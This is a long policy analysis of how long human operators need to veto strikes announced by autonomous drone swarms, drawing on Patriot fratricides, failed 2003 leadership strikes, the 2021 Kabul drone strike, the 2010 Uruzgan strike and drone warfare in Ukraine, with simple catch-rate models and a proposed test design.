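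If the crew had a minute, lack of time to think wasn't the problem. A five-second minimum would have made a difference only if they fired within five seconds of the alert. The inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the system would then have reclassified it. The Ministry of Defence doesn't estimate how long that would have taken, so the shootdown is good evidence for waiting but not for any particular number of seconds. Waiting would also have helped by bringing in new radar data, even if the crew had thought no harder, and reaction-time experiments don't measure that benefit.

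The crew's training helps explain why they didn't use the time. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry also blamed classification rules that covered missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it lacked one set of identification codes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

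American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. This helps ARI's case, because a crew that follows its rules would probably have followed a rule to wait. But ARI's rule would probably not have applied to them, because it exempts defensive systems that intercept incoming missiles, and the crew believed they were intercepting one.

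Patriot commanders added a check after the Tornado shootdown. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless the operator halts it, while in semi-automatic mode it needs his authorisation. Commanders kept the automatic mode but left the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference later made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed an American F/A-18.

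The officer either didn't know the launchers would fire or forgot under pressure. A five-second rule that didn't make clear what happens if the operator does nothing would risk the same confusion. He might believe the drone was waiting for him while it was counting down.

### Ruling a window out and certifying one

Timing data are much better at showing that a window is too short than at showing that it is long enough. If an operator needs a second to notice an alert, three to take in the scene and one to press the control, a two-second window gives him no opportunity to judge the strike, whatever his skill. But this conclusion holds only for the task that the researchers timed. An operator who has been following a truck for five minutes may need only a moment to see that children have climbed out of it.

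A simple formula shows what the timing leaves out. Leaving aside vetoes that operators send by reflex or as a precaution, the catch rate has two parts:

catch rate = share of judgements finished in time × share of finished judgements that are correct

Suppose an effective window of 16 seconds gives operators time to finish judging 95 percent of wrong targets. If they recognise nine in ten of the wrong targets they judge, they catch about 86 percent of all wrong targets. If they recognise only three in ten, because the wrong targets look very much like the right ones, they catch about 29 percent. The timing data are identical in both cases, so they put an upper limit of 95 percent on the catch rate but can't be used to work out the actual rate.

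Experiments on identification aids support the same conclusion. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, the number of friendly targets that participants shot depended on how reliable their rifle-mounted aid was. Using the aid made no practical difference to their average reaction time, so measuring only speed would not have revealed the danger of an unreliable aid.

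Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, that an operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the machine instead of trusting it too much. Extra seconds help him understand the situation and give him time to scrutinise the machine, but he can't learn in that time that the software tends to confuse descending aircraft with missiles.

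Even a measured catch rate doesn't show that a window is long enough, because the length needed also depends on how many of the announced targets are wrong, the harm weight, and how many announcements arrive at once.

### What a fixed number is good for

ARI could accept most of this and still want its five-second rule, since it claims only to set a minimum. A rule against one-second windows would outlaw the worst designs even if some of the remaining ones were also bad. The risk is that manufacturers competing on speed would supply exactly five seconds and answer any complaint by citing the statute. ARI's plan to certify systems before purchase could reduce that risk if certification included the operators' catch rate, but the contents it lists for the accompanying document concern the software.

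Defenders of the five-second figure can also point out that many laws use round numbers that nobody derived from data. A speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that 51 is reckless. That defence works when nearby numbers would serve about as well. But if noticing the prompt and responding to it take four seconds, extending a veto window from five seconds to nine could give the operator five times as long to think.

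The effect of those four extra seconds also depends on how long targets stay. About 6 more targets in every 100 would be lost if targets stay for 60 seconds on average, and about 17 more if they stay for 15. ARI describes five seconds as small enough to be "operationally cheap", which is true for targets that stay for ten minutes but doubtful for the most fleeting ones.

A five-second veto window need not delay a strike if the countdown runs while the munition is in flight. At the Switchblade 600's sprint speed, and with a last abort point 3 seconds before impact, any launch from more than about 400 metres away leaves at least five seconds for a veto. The group doesn't specify whether an engagement begins at launch or at impact, so it is unclear whether the proposed law would allow this.

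The best practical argument for a number is that officials can enforce it. An inspector can check a weapon's records to see whether five seconds passed, but would find it hard to check for "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, the records would look the same whether the operator had studied the truck or been busy with another drone. The group also sets no limit on how many countdowns may run at once, so ten simultaneous five-second windows would comply, leaving the operator an average of half a second for each.

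ARI also argues, without relying on psychology, that a legal minimum would force anyone who wanted to remove the human to justify doing so, instead of leaving others to justify keeping him. That is a sensible reason to have a rule, but it applies equally to a minimum of seven or ten seconds. ARI's main reason for not proposing a longer minimum is its fear that China or Russia would field weapons with no such delay, and driving experiments can't show how much that disadvantage matters.

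### What an adequate test would look like

A direct test would measure how the share of wrong targets that operators catch changes with the length of the veto window. Researchers would put trained operators at the real control station, run simulated missions and plant wrong targets among the announcements. They would randomly vary the window between, say, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 seconds, and add a condition with no time limit. If operators caught 58 percent of the wrong targets in 10 seconds and 60 percent with unlimited time, a window longer than 10 seconds would help them catch few more. Cummings and Mitchell's simulator included a veto and wrong targets, but only one window length.

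Bryant and Smith's experiments are a useful model for choosing the targets in a veto test. A friend and an enemy took the same path from the same starting point in different trials, so their position and route couldn't explain who got shot. A veto test could show a rocket launcher in a clearing in one trial and a truck carrying pipes in the same clearing in another, in the same light and from the same angle.

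The researchers would also have to count vetoes of valid strikes, because an operator who vetoes everything catches every wrong target. Bryant and Smith used a standard measure called sensitivity, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to respond. For vetoes it would be:

d′ = z(share of wrong targets vetoed) − z(share of right targets vetoed)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the operator can't tell right targets from wrong ones. Suppose operators with 5 seconds veto 60 percent of the wrong targets and 10 percent of the right ones, while operators with 15 seconds veto 80 percent and 24 percent. The extra ten seconds raise the catch rate by 20 points, but d′ is about 1.5 in both cases, so the operators are readier to object but no better at telling a launcher from a pipe truck.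 A commander might get the same result in 5 seconds by telling them to veto whenever they are in doubt.

Instructions can have a large effect. In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, people worried so much about shooting friends that they became overly cautious, so the researchers told later participants that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage and that stopping them quickly was critical. Operators in a veto test would need the briefing they would receive in war, because a less urgent one could produce a higher catch rate than any combat unit would achieve.

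Such a test would have to be large. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 350 planted wrong targets at each window length, or 2,100 for six window lengths. If 5 percent of the announcements were wrong, as in the earlier examples, the test would need 42,000 announcements. A hundred operators would each have to judge 420, which takes seven hours at one a minute, and the numbers would have to be larger still because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other. Researchers could save time by making half the targets wrong, but operators who expected an error every other time would check much more carefully than operators who had seen the machine get the last 50 right.

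Boredom and workload also matter. After the two Patriot shootdowns, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A test of short, busy sessions would miss that problem. Some planted targets should appear late in a dull shift, and others when several drones announce strikes at once.

The wrong targets should come from mistakes the software has actually made, since errors invented by engineers may be easier to spot. Some should also come from people trying to fool it, as an enemy would. Even then, the simulation would have limits. Bryant and Smith warn that weather, stress and other conditions of real operations would probably change many of the effects they observed.

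The results would also go out of date. According to ARI, Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding objects in surveillance imagery, was first trained only on images from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. A swarm that moved between such places would make different mistakes, and its operators might find them harder to catch. A catch rate measured with a 10-second veto window in one theatre would then be a poor guide to the other, so researchers would have to repeat the test after each move and each major software change.

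## What happened when strikes on fleeting targets were hurried

Until someone runs such a test, the nearest evidence comes from real strikes that went wrong. In every case below, people chose the target without software announcing a strike, and they usually took minutes or hours rather than seconds. These cases are still useful because investigators later worked out what the attackers knew and when, which gives some idea of whether more time would have changed the result.

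### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

Fifty of the 156 missions against time-sensitive targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were attacks on Iraqi leaders. None killed the intended person, according to *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target* (2003). Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians.

One of the four was the attempt to kill Saddam Hussein in Baghdad on 7 April, which Benitez timed at about an hour. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then on the Joint Staff, said the bombs hit 45 minutes after word came that Saddam might have entered the building. The bomber's flight took 12 of those minutes, which left 33 to interpret the tip, prepare the attack and get a decision from US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Nobody knew how long Saddam would stay, so nobody knew how much time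 was available. Four 2,000-pound bombs killed about 18 civilians, and Saddam survived.

Haste caused some of the harm here. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that staff did not have time for an adequate collateral damage estimate, which predicts how many civilians a strike will harm and helps planners choose the weapon, angle and time of attack. Staff had made these estimates months before the war for targets chosen in advance. An adequate estimate might have led planners to use smaller bombs or call off the attack, but specialists would have needed more minutes to make it. A few extra seconds for the bomber's crew would not have replaced that work.

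If a casualty estimate is too low, a strike can also go ahead without review by the person who could veto it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any target with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties. If a hurried estimate wrongly put the figure at 30 or below, the strike would not have needed his approval.

More time would not have corrected the location. The tip reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone, and the manufacturer claimed only that the phone's position was accurate to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. The bombs were much more accurate, with half expected to land within 13 metres of the aim point. Anyone who asked about the phone's accuracy could have raised this objection in the first minute, but another hour spent studying the building might not have revealed it.

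Human Rights Watch blames this method for the failure of the leadership strikes. Some leaders may instead have been in the buildings and left before the bombs fell, in which case the strikes were too slow. Residents generally believed that the leaders were absent when the bombs hit, which fits both explanations. But one resident near the Baghdad crater said there was no evidence that Saddam or any official had ever been there. In Basra, where a strike on the general Ali Hassan al-Majid killed 17 civilians, neighbours said they had never seen him in the area. Bad intelligence is therefore more likely, although the neighbours could have missed a secret visit.

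Fifty failures in a row also suggest that the targeting was poor. Even if each strike had had a 6 percent chance of killing its target, the chance of fifty straight failures would have been under 5 percent. If 94 of every 100 announced targets were wrong, then even with an operator who caught 80 percent of the errors, striking would be worthwhile in the earlier model only if a wrong strike did less than a third as much harm as a correct one did good.

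### Quick strikes on targets the crews could see

Air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field had a much better record. Apart from attacks with cluster bombs, Human Rights Watch found no civilian casualties directly caused by these strikes. It knew of only one case of aircraft hitting a civilian vehicle, when an American aircraft attacked a bridge as a bus was crossing it. Planners had not prepared these targets before the war either, so quick decisions don't always produce bad strikes.

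Crews attacking tanks could usually see them, whereas the planners of the leadership strikes had to infer from a phone that a person was present. Iraqi units also tended to stay away from civilian areas, according to a paper on human control of autonomous weapons by CNA (2018), an American research organisation. Mistakes in attacking those units were therefore less likely to kill civilians, however quickly the crew decided.

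Pilots can correctly identify a vehicle as military and still mistake whose it is. CNA describes how the pilots of two American A-10 aircraft spotted a convoy near Basra on 28 March 2003. They saw something orange on the vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking them as friendly. Their controller told them that friendly forces were well clear of the area. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. To spare civilians, they attacked before the convoy reached a nearby village. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four.

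This is the closest real case to Trabucco's scene, in which a vehicle's approach to houses sets the deadline. The pilots were hurrying for a humane reason, and they had spotted the right clue and asked the right question. If they had waited another fifteen seconds, the same controller would probably have given them the same wrong answer. A closer look at the orange panels or a second source on where the British were might have helped.

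### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack on American forces at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed three men and seven children in the city. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the strike was meant for the planners of the airport attack. One of the dead was an aid worker named Ahmadi.

The operators had plenty of time to watch. *Video footage showed at least 1 child near site*, a reposted news report, says that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed a series of assumptions made over eight hours. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), he thought the airport attack had put the operators on high alert and contributed to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. More time would have helped only if it had brought information that the operators couldn't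 fit with what they already believed.

The last two minutes before the launch are a better test of a veto window. Video from the start of that period showed a child in the compound, but CBS News reports that nobody noticed the child in real time. If anyone in the strike cell, the group running the attack, had noticed, they would have had up to two minutes to speak up, eight times as long as a 15-second window.

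Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" unless one was looking, according to Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). He had watched the video knowing how the strike ended, so he may overestimate how easily a careful observer would have found the child. But his account suggests that no one in the strike cell had the job of looking for civilians, and two minutes might have been enough for such a person to find the child.

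A veto prompted by the child would have corrected only part of the mistake. The crew could have waited for the child to leave and then killed Ahmadi, still believing that he was a terrorist. Even with no launch to hurry anyone, the Pentagon maintained for weeks that the mission had succeeded, and called the strike a "tragic mistake" only on 17 September, 19 days afterwards. The delay shows that time alone doesn't make an organisation reconsider an identification, but it is weak evidence of how quickly an operator might change his mind, because officials had reasons to defend the strike.

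Said's review found no violation of law and no negligence, which disappointed the president of the charity that employed Ahmadi. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the review did find communication breakdowns and errors in carrying out the strike. Said wanted a better cross-check, with someone asking what else the operators could be seeing. An operator with a veto could ask that question but would need information from outside the video to answer it.

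### A warning that never reached the commander

In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a strike went ahead even though imagery analysts had noticed children. According to CNA, a Predator drone watched two SUVs, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. An American special forces team in the area had received intelligence of an impending attack, and the Predator's crew assumed that the vehicles were hostile. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the people inside could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team.

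Analysts at another location studied the video and told the crew that children were present. The analysts had no direct line to the ground team, which was responsible for deciding whether to attack. The crew often described the scene to the team in more aggressive terms than the analysts had used, and the team never learned about the children. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a study of American operations in Afghanistan by Sewall, Lewis and colleagues (2010), reports that 23 civilians were killed and 12 wounded.

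The team could have waited, since the vehicles would have needed about 18 minutes to drive 12 kilometres back towards it at 40 kilometres an hour. But a pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to pass on the analysts' report. The ground team could have stopped the strike but did not know about the children, and the analysts who did know had no way to tell the team.

The helicopter pilots stopped the attack themselves when they saw brightly coloured clothes, of the kind Afghan women wear, as people ran from the vehicles. They radioed that there might be civilian casualties. Stopping may have saved some of the survivors. A swarm that sends several munitions at one group of vehicles would lose the chance to stop partway through if the munitions all arrived together.

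### Whether patience cost the mission

About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they mistook for enemies, according to CNA. In one case, soldiers in Kunar province who had been attacked every day for a week saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge, near a position the enemy had attacked from before. None of the four wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the shoulder. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

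Watching longer might well have helped in Kunar, because the longer people gather grass, the less it looks like digging a fighting position. Sewall and colleagues found that troops did not always use "tactical patience" (holding fire to learn more) when they could have, and that this contributed to civilian casualties. Most of the casualties came from unplanned uses of force, such as shootings at checkpoints and air support for troops in a fight.

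In July 2009 McChrystal, who by then commanded the international force in Afghanistan, issued a directive urging troops to consider alternatives before using heavy weapons. Air attacks caused about 50 percent fewer civilian casualties in the first half of 2010 than in the first half of 2009, even though more troops had arrived. Sewall and colleagues say the fall in air incidents is consistent with the directive but does not prove that it worked. Aircrews were also using smaller weapons, asking ground commanders more questions and attacking fewer compounds, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from waiting. Civilian casualties from checkpoint shootings and direct fire rose over the same period, and the total number caused by the coalition stayed roughly constant.

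*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a Pentagon office that collects lessons from operations, found that efforts to reduce civilian casualties had "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and did not increase friendly casualties. CNA repeats the finding. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Larry Lewis wrote the 2013 paper, was the lead analyst of the 2010 study and supplied much of the analysis that CNA cites. The 2013 paper also gives no figures for effectiveness. Its finding covers a set of changes made across a counterinsurgency, in which avoiding civilian deaths was part of the mission. A commander trying to destroy rocket launchers before they fire might measure success differently.

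Sewall and colleagues give one example involving a fleeting enemy. In 2008, American forces in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, combined new tactics, pooled intelligence and precise weapons, which let them fight effectively among civilians. Their success suggests that better information can sometimes replace extra waiting, but not that waiting has no drawbacks.

### What waiting cost

Waiting can let a dangerous target escape, as the Scud hunt of 1991 showed, but such losses are much less well documented than mistaken strikes, which leave bodies and angry relatives and sometimes lead to an inquiry. When a fighter walks away before anyone fires, there is little to investigate.

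Official procedures made this imbalance worse. Sewall and colleagues found that reporting rules in Afghanistan commonly required reports only of bad news, so the researchers could not compare the number of civilian casualty incidents with the number of times troops held back and avoided harm. Such rules would also have left out the times when holding back let a fighter escape. An August 2003 Air Force study cited by Human Rights Watch found no mechanism for measuring how well the time-sensitive targeting process performed.

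Most evidence that delaying or breaking off attacks did harm is testimony. Some troops told Sewall and colleagues that breaking off a fight gave the enemy time to regroup and harm their comrades before the troops could attack again. When pressed for specific concerns, most soldiers and marines described delays in getting air support, or fear of such delays. One Army brigade required a senior officer at a command post to approve every weapon released from the air, and the researchers concluded that such centralised approval slowed some engagements.

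Some of the blame on McChrystal's directive was misplaced. After a battle at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops believed that the directive had denied them air support. An investigation found that communications had broken down at a higher headquarters, and the directive specifically allowed force in situations like theirs. Marine units in the south said that the directive had stopped strikes they wanted but none they needed.

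Delay is most clearly harmful when it leaves troops under fire. Human Rights Watch has asked the United States not to carry out air strikes without an adequate collateral damage estimate, even in those situations. That rule would protect civilians from hasty bombing, but soldiers could die while someone prepared the estimate. A veto window would cause a much shorter delay, which would matter most when the target was already shooting.

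Letting a fighter go can also lead to civilian deaths, since a commander who holds fire to protect one family may leave a bomb-maker free to kill another. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of casualties that the international force caused in Afghanistan, notes that insurgents caused more than 80 percent of all civilian casualties there.

Other targets escaped but were caught later. Coalition forces captured al-Majid in August 2003, four and a half months after the strike that missed him. By mid-November, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis had died, surrendered or been captured. But the coalition had an army occupying the country. A swarm attacking far behind enemy lines might never find the same launcher again, so these captures don't show that its commander could wait without losing the target.

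### Which mistakes more seconds would catch

The table shows whether watching for another fifteen seconds would have made a difference. Kabul appears twice because misidentifying the target and failing to notice the child were separate mistakes.

| Strike | Time before the attack | Evidence against the strike | Would 15 more seconds have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein, Baghdad, 2003 | 45 minutes | The phone's position was accurate only to 100 metres | No |
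| British convoy, Basra, 2003 | Not given | Orange markings on the vehicles | Probably not, since the controller had ruled out friendly forces |
| Vehicles in Uruzgan, 2010 | About 3.5 hours | The analysts' report of children | Only if the report had reached the ground team |
| Ahmadi's identity, Kabul, 2021 | About 8 hours | He worked for a charity | No |
| Child in the compound, Kabul, 2021 | 2 minutes after the child appeared | The child was visible on video | Possibly, if someone had been looking for civilians |

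Extra seconds help most when the scene changes late, such as when a child enters a courtyard or a bus drives onto a bridge. The operator can notice the change by comparing the scene with what he saw a moment earlier, without knowing anything about the target's past. The extra seconds help only if they come after the change.

A longer look usually doesn't correct an early misidentification, because the operator interprets each new detail in light of it. Someone with different knowledge can sometimes correct the mistake quickly. In another case that CNA describes, American snipers killed a man carrying something that looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them then realised that he was a local farmer. Asking the police first might have taken only a few seconds.

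Sewall and colleagues found some broader support for this in 78 incidents over four months. Incidents with civilian casualties were about three times as likely when foreign forces operated alone as when they worked with Afghan forces. The comparison doesn't account for how dangerous or difficult the missions were, so local knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

In the earlier model, the operator could eventually catch 80 percent of wrong targets. If most mistakes resembled the false identity in Kabul, that limit might be 30 percent. With H at 20 and an average remaining dwell of 60 seconds, the best window would barely change, from 16 seconds to 17, but nearly three wrong strikes per 100 announcements would go ahead instead of one. Extra seconds would still catch late changes and lose targets at the same rate, so the best window length is a poor guide to how safe the strikes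 are.

The officers watching Kabul formed their mistaken belief over hours, whereas a swarm operator would receive a finished classification and might be seeing the target for the first time. He would have less reason to defend the classification, but he would know less about the target and might trust the software too much. These cases can't show which effect would be stronger. The pressure on him could be just as great, because an attack three days earlier would still worry him and might lead his commander to accept weaker evidence from the software.

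A swarm could also repeat a mistaken method much faster. The Americans carried out fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders without killing any of them, partly because nobody established in time that the earlier strikes had failed. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that damage assessment was "broken" and couldn't keep up with the battlefield. If a swarm announced one strike a minute and checking the first took 45 minutes, more than 40 further strikes could go ahead before anyone learned that the software was choosing the wrong targets.

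## Whether a vanishing target justifies less checking

Haste contributed to some of those mistaken strikes, but a commander who sees a rocket launcher about to drive off can still argue that he has to attack before anyone finishes checking. The argument for a very short veto window, or for none, rests on five claims:

1. The target will soon be out of reach.
2. Losing it would be costly.
3. The veto window is what would lose it.
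4. The software chooses targets reliably enough to need little checking.
5. An opponent whose weapons don't wait for a human will win.

All four claims other than the one about opponents have to be true of the same strike. If each were independently true of 80 percent of strikes, all four would be true of about 41 percent. The argument could therefore justify a shorter window for some strikes without justifying one for the whole swarm.

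### A fleeting target and a dangerous one

A commander can often accept losing a target that is about to leave. A supply truck may vanish in twenty seconds and come back along the same road tomorrow, while a launcher crew preparing to fire on a town may stay put for ten minutes. In the earlier model, how soon targets leave determines the average remaining dwell, and the damage a surviving target will do affects the harm weight, H.

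With 5 percent of announced targets wrong, an average remaining dwell of 60 seconds and H at 20, the model's best window was 16 seconds. If the target is a launcher about to fire, and destroying it is worth five times as much as destroying an ordinary vehicle, H falls to 4 and the best window falls to zero, although a window of about seven seconds does almost as well.

So in the model, danger can justify less checking. But the judgement that a target is dangerous can fail along with the identification. If the software mistakes a crane on a building site for a launcher raising its missile, it will also report that a launch is near. The strikes that look most urgent may therefore include a higher share of wrong targets than the rest. If 10 percent of them are wrong, the best window is 11 seconds even with H at 4.

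### Operators killed and links cut

The advocates' best evidence comes from Ukraine. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security and intelligence website, collects much of it. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Wounded soldiers wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. Frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of the troops they should have, and some have only 30 percent. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants fully autonomous drones.

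These losses are a strong argument for moving operators away from the front but a weaker one for a short veto window, because an operator in a distant city is as safe with 16 seconds to object as with none. The case for a short window is better for a crew near the front, since the radio link it keeps open for a veto may help the enemy find it.

The shortage of operators makes checking harder. Suppose a brigade has ten operators, each reviewing one strike at a time with a 16-second window, and loses seven of them. If the swarm keeps announcing strikes at the same rate, the remaining three have about 4.8 seconds per strike. In the model, the catch rate falls from 74 percent to 24 percent. The commander can drop the check, but he can also have the swarm announce fewer strikes at once.

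Jamming is a different problem, because an operator who has lost the link can't veto a strike, however long the window. Advocates of autonomy can fairly argue that if drones break off whenever they lose the link, an enemy can defend itself with a jammer. That supports letting a drone finish an attack alone, perhaps on a target that a person chose before the link failed, but it doesn't justify shortening the veto window while the link still works.

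Most drones in Ukraine seem to fit that pattern. The Cipher Brief's article says that full autonomy is rare and that autonomy mainly helps drones steer in the final approach, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. In most systems, an operator still approves attacks or can override them.

The veto window itself causes missed targets mainly when a drone is already close and has to wait. Cheap drones reduce that loss because a commander who has many can often keep one circling or send another after the same target. Attack drones cost as little as $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion to buy them in 2025, enough for seven million at that price.

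### Two reported attacks without approval

The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two attacks in which drones appear to have struck without a human approving the particular target.

In the first attack, about two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. The reporting behind the article presents the attack as a one-time test. Kokhanovskyy is the only witness the article names, and as a manufacturer he has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that drones could attack this way, not that the soldiers would have escaped if someone had taken fifteen seconds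 to look at them.

In the second attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it was flying with no link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

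The evidence for this attack is stronger because investigators could examine the drone, but the attack doesn't support the argument that fleeting targets justify less checking. The propane tanks at the petrol station were fixed in place, so the Russians had time to choose the target and study what stood around it. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building or called off the attack, and a lack of time doesn't explain why no pilot was in control.

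Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in such attacks nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) cautions more generally that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack. It is therefore hard to check claims that autonomous drones have proved effective in combat, or that they have run out of control.

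### How reliable the software would have to be

If software never chose a wrong target, a veto window would only let some correct targets escape. Real software makes errors, and the earlier model gives the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. The table uses an H of 20. Its last column shows roughly how many test targets the software would have to get through without a mistake to give 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below that limit.

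| Average remaining dwell | No window is best if fewer targets are wrong than | Faultless test targets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 0.13%, or 1 in 775 | 2,300 |
| 60 seconds | 1.1%, or 1 in 90 | 280 |
| 15 seconds | 2.8%, or 1 in 36 | 110 |

The model therefore gives some support to the idea that a vanishing target justifies less checking. The software error rate at which a window becomes worthwhile is about 20 times as high for targets that stay for 15 seconds on average as for targets that stay for ten minutes. But a swarm that struck at the 2.8 percent limit with no window would hit nearly three wrong targets in every hundred announcements, harming the people in those vehicles.

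The tests would also have to resemble combat conditions, because a faultless record on 110 tanks in a desert is weak evidence of how a system would perform on trucks near a village.

Approval rates alone can't establish that targeting software is reliable, though commanders may be tempted to use them as evidence. Ukraine's Avengers system, which analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers doesn't fire weapons, and people still validate its targets. According to The Cipher Brief's article, such validation becomes a fiction when exhausted analysts approve whatever appears, which it says has already happened in Gaza. If analysts approved 99 percent of targets, commanders couldn't tell from that rate whether the software was very accurate or the analysts had stopped looking.

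The volume of targets doesn't in itself force analysts to hurry. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, which is far too many for one person, but ten analysts on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each. The length of a check depends on how many analysts Ukraine can spare, and Ukraine is short of people.

Witnesses raised similar worries at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, reported by Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. The Pentagon listed "fast, precise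 and resilient kill chains" among the aims of its 2023 AI strategy.

Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief extends this worry, arguing that there is little point in using AI if the human checks everything again, and little point in having the human if he doesn't. But a reviewer can add something without repeating the software's work. The Afghan police who recognised a farmer after American snipers had shot him needed no new analysis of the image. The article accepts that in some work reviewers catch obvious errors that AI is structurally bad at recognising, though it says such errors are becoming rarer.

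### An opponent that does not wait

The same article makes the strongest case for the claim about opponents. It argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, and that an enemy who removes the person will act orders of magnitude faster. Its main evidence comes from cyber attacks. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026, so a defender who waits for a person to approve each repair may be too late.

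The argument applies poorly to drones, because a drone has to fly to its target. Suppose two swarms' launchers are 3 kilometres apart, each swarm finds the other's at the same moment, and both use munitions that fly at the Switchblade 600's sprint speed. The swarm with no veto window hits after 58 seconds. If the other swarm holds its munition on the ground for a 16-second veto countdown, it hits after 74 seconds, which is 28 percent longer. If it runs the countdown during the flight, it also hits after 58 seconds.

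A veto window is a real disadvantage at close range. Without one, a munition launched from 300 metres arrives after about 6 seconds. With a 16-second window that runs during the flight, it arrives after about 19 seconds, because it can't pass its last abort point, 3 seconds before impact, until the window closes. A target launcher that needed 10 seconds to fire could do so before it was hit. The claim therefore has some force when both sides are close and can see each other's weapons, but much less when a drone is hunting a truck that can't fire back.

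Giving up checks for speed can also hurt the attacker. An enemy who learned what the software looks for could put out decoys, and the swarm would quickly attack them. A human check would not be certain to prevent this, because Iraq's high-quality decoys fooled human crews in 1991.

Officials have made the argument from speed for years, usually about particular missions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North America's air defence. In 2020 he told senators that the military had to move from a "human in the loop" to a "human on the loop" to decide at the "speed of relevance". He added that machines would still identify key areas in which humans had to decide, for ethical and moral reasons. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every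 autonomous decision. DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, objects that being in or on the loop implies nothing about how well the human judges. An officer who accepts O'Shaughnessy's point still has to decide how long the human on the loop should have to intervene.

The Cipher Brief's second article also doesn't go as far as advocates need, because it says its reasoning doesn't mean rushing to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

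### Intercepting a missile and attacking a person

Defence against incoming weapons is the best case for machine speed. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. If hundreds of drones attack a city at once, waiting for approvals could kill more civilians than letting the interceptors fire under rules people set beforehand.

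An operator who waits during such an attack lets the enemy's weapon reach its target, while a wrong interception usually destroys an unmanned object. If that object is a friendly drone worth about as much as an enemy one, H is about 1. With that H and 5 percent of announcements wrong, the model favors having no veto window for targets that stay in reach for a minute or less on average. Mistakenly striking a bus is far worse, and the truck on the road may not be about to hurt anyone.

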